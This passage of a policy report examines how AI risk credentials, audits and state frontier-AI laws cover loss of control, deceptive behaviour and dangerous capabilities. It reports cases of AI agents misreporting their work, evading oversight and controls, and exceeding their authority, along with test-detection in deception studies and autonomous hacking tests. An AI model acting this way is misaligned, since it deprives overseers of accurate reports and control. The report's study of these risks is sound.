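Experience is the most convincing alternative to training as an explanation for which risks practitioners notice. According to Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm that summarised McKinsey's 2025 survey, the risks that companies were working on largely matched the ones that had already caused them trouble. Nearly a third of respondents reported harm from inaccurate output. Tinkoff and colleagues found something similar in 2026 among the 92 respondents whose companies profit most from AI. These companies were more than three times as likely as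 others to use agents widely in most parts of the business, and much more likely to be working on unauthorised or unintended actions. They probably learned about this risk from using agents, which sometimes do things nobody asked for, rather than from training.

If experience is the main influence on which risks practitioners notice, they should start to notice loss of control as AI agents spread, whatever the exams cover. Experience would help less with deceptive behaviour, because practitioners can't learn from a false report they don't notice.

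## Should every practitioner learn about the missing risks?

Most practitioners should probably learn the basics of loss of control, deceptive model behaviour and dangerous capabilities, but few need to study them in depth. Developers can do far more about these risks than their customers can, and ordinary harms such as errors and discrimination are much more common. The lessons can therefore be short, but they should still be taught, especially at companies whose AI agents can make payments or change records. Auditors need much more training, because from 2028 Illinois will require independent auditors to check how the largest developers manage severe risks. None of the credentials examined here prepares someone for that job on its own.

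### Are these risks the developer's job?

Suppliers and customers often divide responsibility for software. Under Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI, a company that buys a finished product such as Copilot is mainly responsible for how its staff use it, while Microsoft is responsible for the model and its safety systems. A new Illinois law similarly governs how developers build the most powerful systems, not how other businesses use them, as MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* explains.

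There is a good case for leaving these risks to developers. A hospital can't retrain a language model, and it has no researchers who could test whether the model is deceptive. Training a compliance officer at each of ten thousand customers to worry about a fault doesn't remove it from the model, while a fix by the developer benefits every customer at once.

This division of labour worked well recently when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, so its customers didn't need any training to avoid the model's problems. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive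 than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose its actions.

A model can pass its developer's tests and still have some of the faults they check for. OpenAI has warned that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, can at times evade human oversight. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited cyber requests in a test of attempts to get around its safeguards. That was up from 59 per cent for an earlier model, but about one request in twelve still got through.

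Some deployers also run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and use without the developer's supervision. The best of these trail closed models in cyber skills by only four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Their safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models. A company that runs such a model on its own computers has to do its own monitoring.

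### What can a deployer do?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical of the risks themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they rank catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative risk they discuss. They expect organisations to control AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and narrow permissions. These methods help regardless of what causes a fault. An agent with few permissions can do less damage whether it is deceptive, hacked or badly programmed.

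If they are right, a practitioner could apply good controls without learning the theory of loss of control. But the clothes shop's refund agent got around familiar controls because nobody had considered that it might. Someone who knew about that risk would have put the same kinds of controls where the agent couldn't avoid them.

Deployers also make some decisions that no developer can make for them, such as which supplier to use, what an agent can access and when to switch it off. The Berkeley researchers' profile on agents therefore includes tasks for buyers. Many organisations may not be ready to switch an agent off, since more than half of the European professionals in ISACA's poll didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system.

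The new state laws will also give deployers more to read. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the disclosures and audits in Illinois will reshape vendor contracts, procurement checks and incident plans, even though the legal duties fall on a few very large developers. A hospital's purchasing manager could soon receive a supplier's summary of its tests for loss of control. She should know what those tests were for, though she doesn't have to repeat them.

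Deployers may also be victims of dangerous capabilities. An insurance firm can't make somebody else's model worse at hacking, but it can fix its own weak passwords and rehearse restoring its data. In December, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, published new results on hacking. The country's National Cyber Security Centre then told organisations in general, not just AI developers, to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

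### Do common harms deserve all the time?

If the hospital's tool writes 1,000 patient summaries a day and one in 500 leaves out an allergy, it produces two dangerous summaries every day. Nobody can give a comparable figure for agents that resist being switched off. The IAPP had sensible reasons for preferring practical duties to theoretical questions, and NIST's warning about wasting scarce resources supports that choice.

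Some critics think talk of extreme risk is itself harmful. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm AI was already doing, such as the exploitation of workers. They stressed that these harms come from the choices of people and companies.

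This last point is a useful warning for anyone who teaches about deceptive behaviour. The shop gave its agent access to customer accounts and then relied on the agent's own summaries. If the shop tells customers that the agent "deceived" everyone, it may sound as if nobody is to blame for the missing refunds. A good course would make clear that a company answers for what its agents do.

Less evidence supports the idea that concern about extreme risks crowds out concern about present ones. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the UK. Reading about existential risks from AI did not make people less worried about its immediate harms.

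Study time is more limited than concern, though, because each new exam question takes the place of another. The choice of questions should therefore depend on how much a candidate would gain from one more hour on each subject. A privacy lawyer who has already spent five hours revising the law will learn little from a sixth, but her first hour on deceptive behaviour may cover material that is completely new to her. A small addition is therefore easy to justify, but by the tenth hour on deception she would probably gain more from going back to bias and privacy.

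### Does it matter whether a risk has a name?

A case in the philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) shows how much a name can matter. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly harassed her. She left in the 1970s and applied for unemployment benefits, but there was no accepted term for what had happened to her. She cited "personal reasons", and officials rejected her claim. Women who met to discuss such experiences then began to use the term "sexual harassment". Wood had always known that something was wrong, but the new term made such treatment much easier to report.

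An agent's false summary is far less serious, but employees may have the same difficulty reporting it. MIRI had a similar concern when it asked NIST for a separate category for misalignment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* now covers some of these problems. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of an advanced model that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

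The refund agent's behaviour is far too minor to count as a critical incident. But the law requires the state to let members of the public report critical incidents too, and a nurse or an office worker will only report one if she recognises what she has seen.

Learning new names for risks can also lead to false reports. Staff who have just learned about deception might report every mistaken summary as a lie, which would waste a lot of time. Courses can avoid most of this by teaching people to report what they observe. For example, a clerk can confirm that an agent's report doesn't match its log without deciding what the agent was trying to do.

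### Is "speculative" still a fair description?

NIST left "speculative" risks out of its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. The evidence since then is strong for dangerous capabilities, fairly good for deceptive behaviour and weaker for lasting loss of control.

The AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 a model completed one of these tests for the first time, but the network was small and weakly defended. By December two OpenAI models, working without human help, had beaten the hardest network the institute had built (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 (Constantin). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

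The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models had their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. The results are still very good evidence of a dangerous capability, though they don't show that anyone with a ChatGPT account can break into a real company. An open-weight model could match these results by mid-2027 if open models stayed four to seven months behind, but the AI Security Institute cautions that past gaps don't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

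In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a joint study in which models from several leading developers sometimes hid or misrepresented what they were doing. Extra training made this much rarer but did not eliminate it, and part of the improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested. Because the situations were artificial, the study can't show how often agents mislead people at work. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a year later adds useful evidence because Astra was a commercial model that OpenAI had planned to sell within weeks.

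Milder forms of loss of control have also occurred. Besides OpenAI's warning about Astra, the Milwaukee Sun mentions experimental systems that breached their safeguards, including an OpenAI model that accessed an Australian health database. These cases don't establish that people permanently lost control, so it is reasonable to call that outcome speculative, but it would be misleading to describe agents that exceed their authority or misreport their work that way.

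If NIST applied its 2024 rule today, both of those problems would belong in the profile.

### What do the state laws require?

Three US states now have laws on frontier developers. All three apply to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and the main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
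|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The Illinois law requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". California's law has the same clause, and New York's follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

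The clause doesn't name NIST or ISO, but their documents are obvious candidates. A developer could cite its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate here, though the public would learn very little about severe risks from it. But the laws don't depend on the standards for their list of risks. Illinois defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The definition therefore also covers customers losing control of a model.

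### What must an auditor in Illinois be able to do?

The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first in the country to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Each year the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frontier frameworks, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. A lead auditor signs the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

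Lawmakers argued about who could do the audits. In May the Republican leader in the state Senate, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then set requirements for auditors. Curran became a co-sponsor, and the House passed the bill 110 to 0, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records.

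The amended text is still quite flexible. It requires the auditor to be competent to perform the audit, which includes "experience employing or contracting with individuals" who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring a few safety researchers, and the lead auditor who signs the report might know little about the subject. The law doesn't require a personal credential. Its wording is a little weaker than Morrison Foerster's summary, which says the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety.

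None of the credentials compared here would cover the whole job:

| What the law requires | Closest credential | What the auditor would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| An audit that follows accepted auditing standards | AAIA or ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | Very little |
| A detailed assessment of internal controls | AAIA | A definition of "internal controls", which the law doesn't give |
| A check on how the developer assesses catastrophic risk | SecAI+, for cyberattacks | Training on weapons, loss of control and deception |
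| Experience of employing or contracting with frontier safety experts | None | The experts |

The third row is the most important. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for deceptive behaviour and to delay the release if the model fails. An auditor with ISACA's audit credential asks for proof and receives a test report with the right date and signature and a passing score. The auditor would have good reason to record that the developer kept its promise.

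A specialist would ask whether the model could detect that it was being tested. If it could, its passing score might be poor evidence of how it behaves at other times. She would also ask who set the threshold for passing, because the law lets each developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An auditor can report that a developer met a weak threshold without having to say that it was weak.

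Audit skills are still valuable here. A safety researcher with no audit experience might accept a manager's account of a test without asking for the original results, or fail to notice that the developer had shown her only the best ones. The obvious solution is a team with both auditors and safety researchers.

Such teams could come from accounting firms or research groups. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, expects developers could use the four largest accounting firms, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. He also mentions smaller research groups such as METR, which tests what models can do on their own. The accounting firms would need to hire researchers, and the research groups would need people who know how to run an audit.

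Independence may be harder to arrange than expertise. The law prohibits either side from having a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results. But it doesn't define "financial interest", and a large accounting firm may want to sell the same developer other services.

Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, raised a different objection, telling senators that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards or certifications. She was right that neither exists for this work, but exam boards had little reason to create a certificate for a job that no law required. The 2028 deadline gives them a reason to create one and about a year to do it.

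### Which remedy would help most?

There are at least four ways to teach people about these risks or have someone check for them:

| Remedy | Who it would reach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few more exam questions | Everyone who takes the exam | Quick and cheap | Little depth |
| A specialist credential | Auditors and people who test models | Enough time for difficult material | Very few customers |
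| A profile on top of the NIST framework | Teams that already use NIST | Detailed advice in a familiar form | Voluntary and easy to overlook |
| Frontier auditing bodies | The largest developers | Direct access to internal evidence | No direct help for deployers |

The exam questions would be the easiest to add. One hour is about 3 per cent of the IAPP's recommended 30, and the same share of the 85 scored questions is two or three. The IAPP could fit them into an existing domain by adding one more example of a reason to deactivate a model, such as evidence that a system has exceeded its authority or misreported its work. Instructors would then have to explain what that evidence looks like.

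One exam question could ask what to do first when an AI agent's summaries disagree with the bank's records (restrict the agent's access and preserve the logs). Two or three questions won't make anyone an expert, and a candidate could get them all wrong and still pass. But a small change to a popular syllabus would reach far more people than a very good specialist course, and course sellers have quickly copied the IAPP's past changes.

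A specialist credential would suit auditors better, but it may not make commercial sense. If ten developers each needed an audit team of 20, the market would be about 200 people. The material would also date quickly. In eight months, the AI Security Institute's results went from one weakly defended network to its hardest one, so an exam could be badly out of date within months. An existing board might instead add a short frontier module, updated each year, to its audit credential.

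Profiles such as Berkeley's already contain much of the missing advice. They are most useful to a team that knows it has a problem and wants detailed guidance. NIST could reach many more people by covering the same risks in its own profile, which Texas law gives companies a reason to follow.

An auditing body can examine internal evidence at the largest developers, which no exam can do. AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, works on how outside experts should audit frontier companies. It proposes several levels of assurance so that readers can tell a quick review from a deep one. According to DLA Piper (2026), two members of Congress have circulated a draft bill under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit frontier developers. A licence could set the technical requirements that Illinois left open, and it would apply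 to the whole audit team instead of one certified person.

Auditing bodies would help deployers only indirectly, through the reports developers publish. From 2028 a hospital will be able to read an independent auditor's findings on its supplier before it renews a contract. Its compliance officer will learn much more from that report if her training has covered why a developer would test a model for deception.
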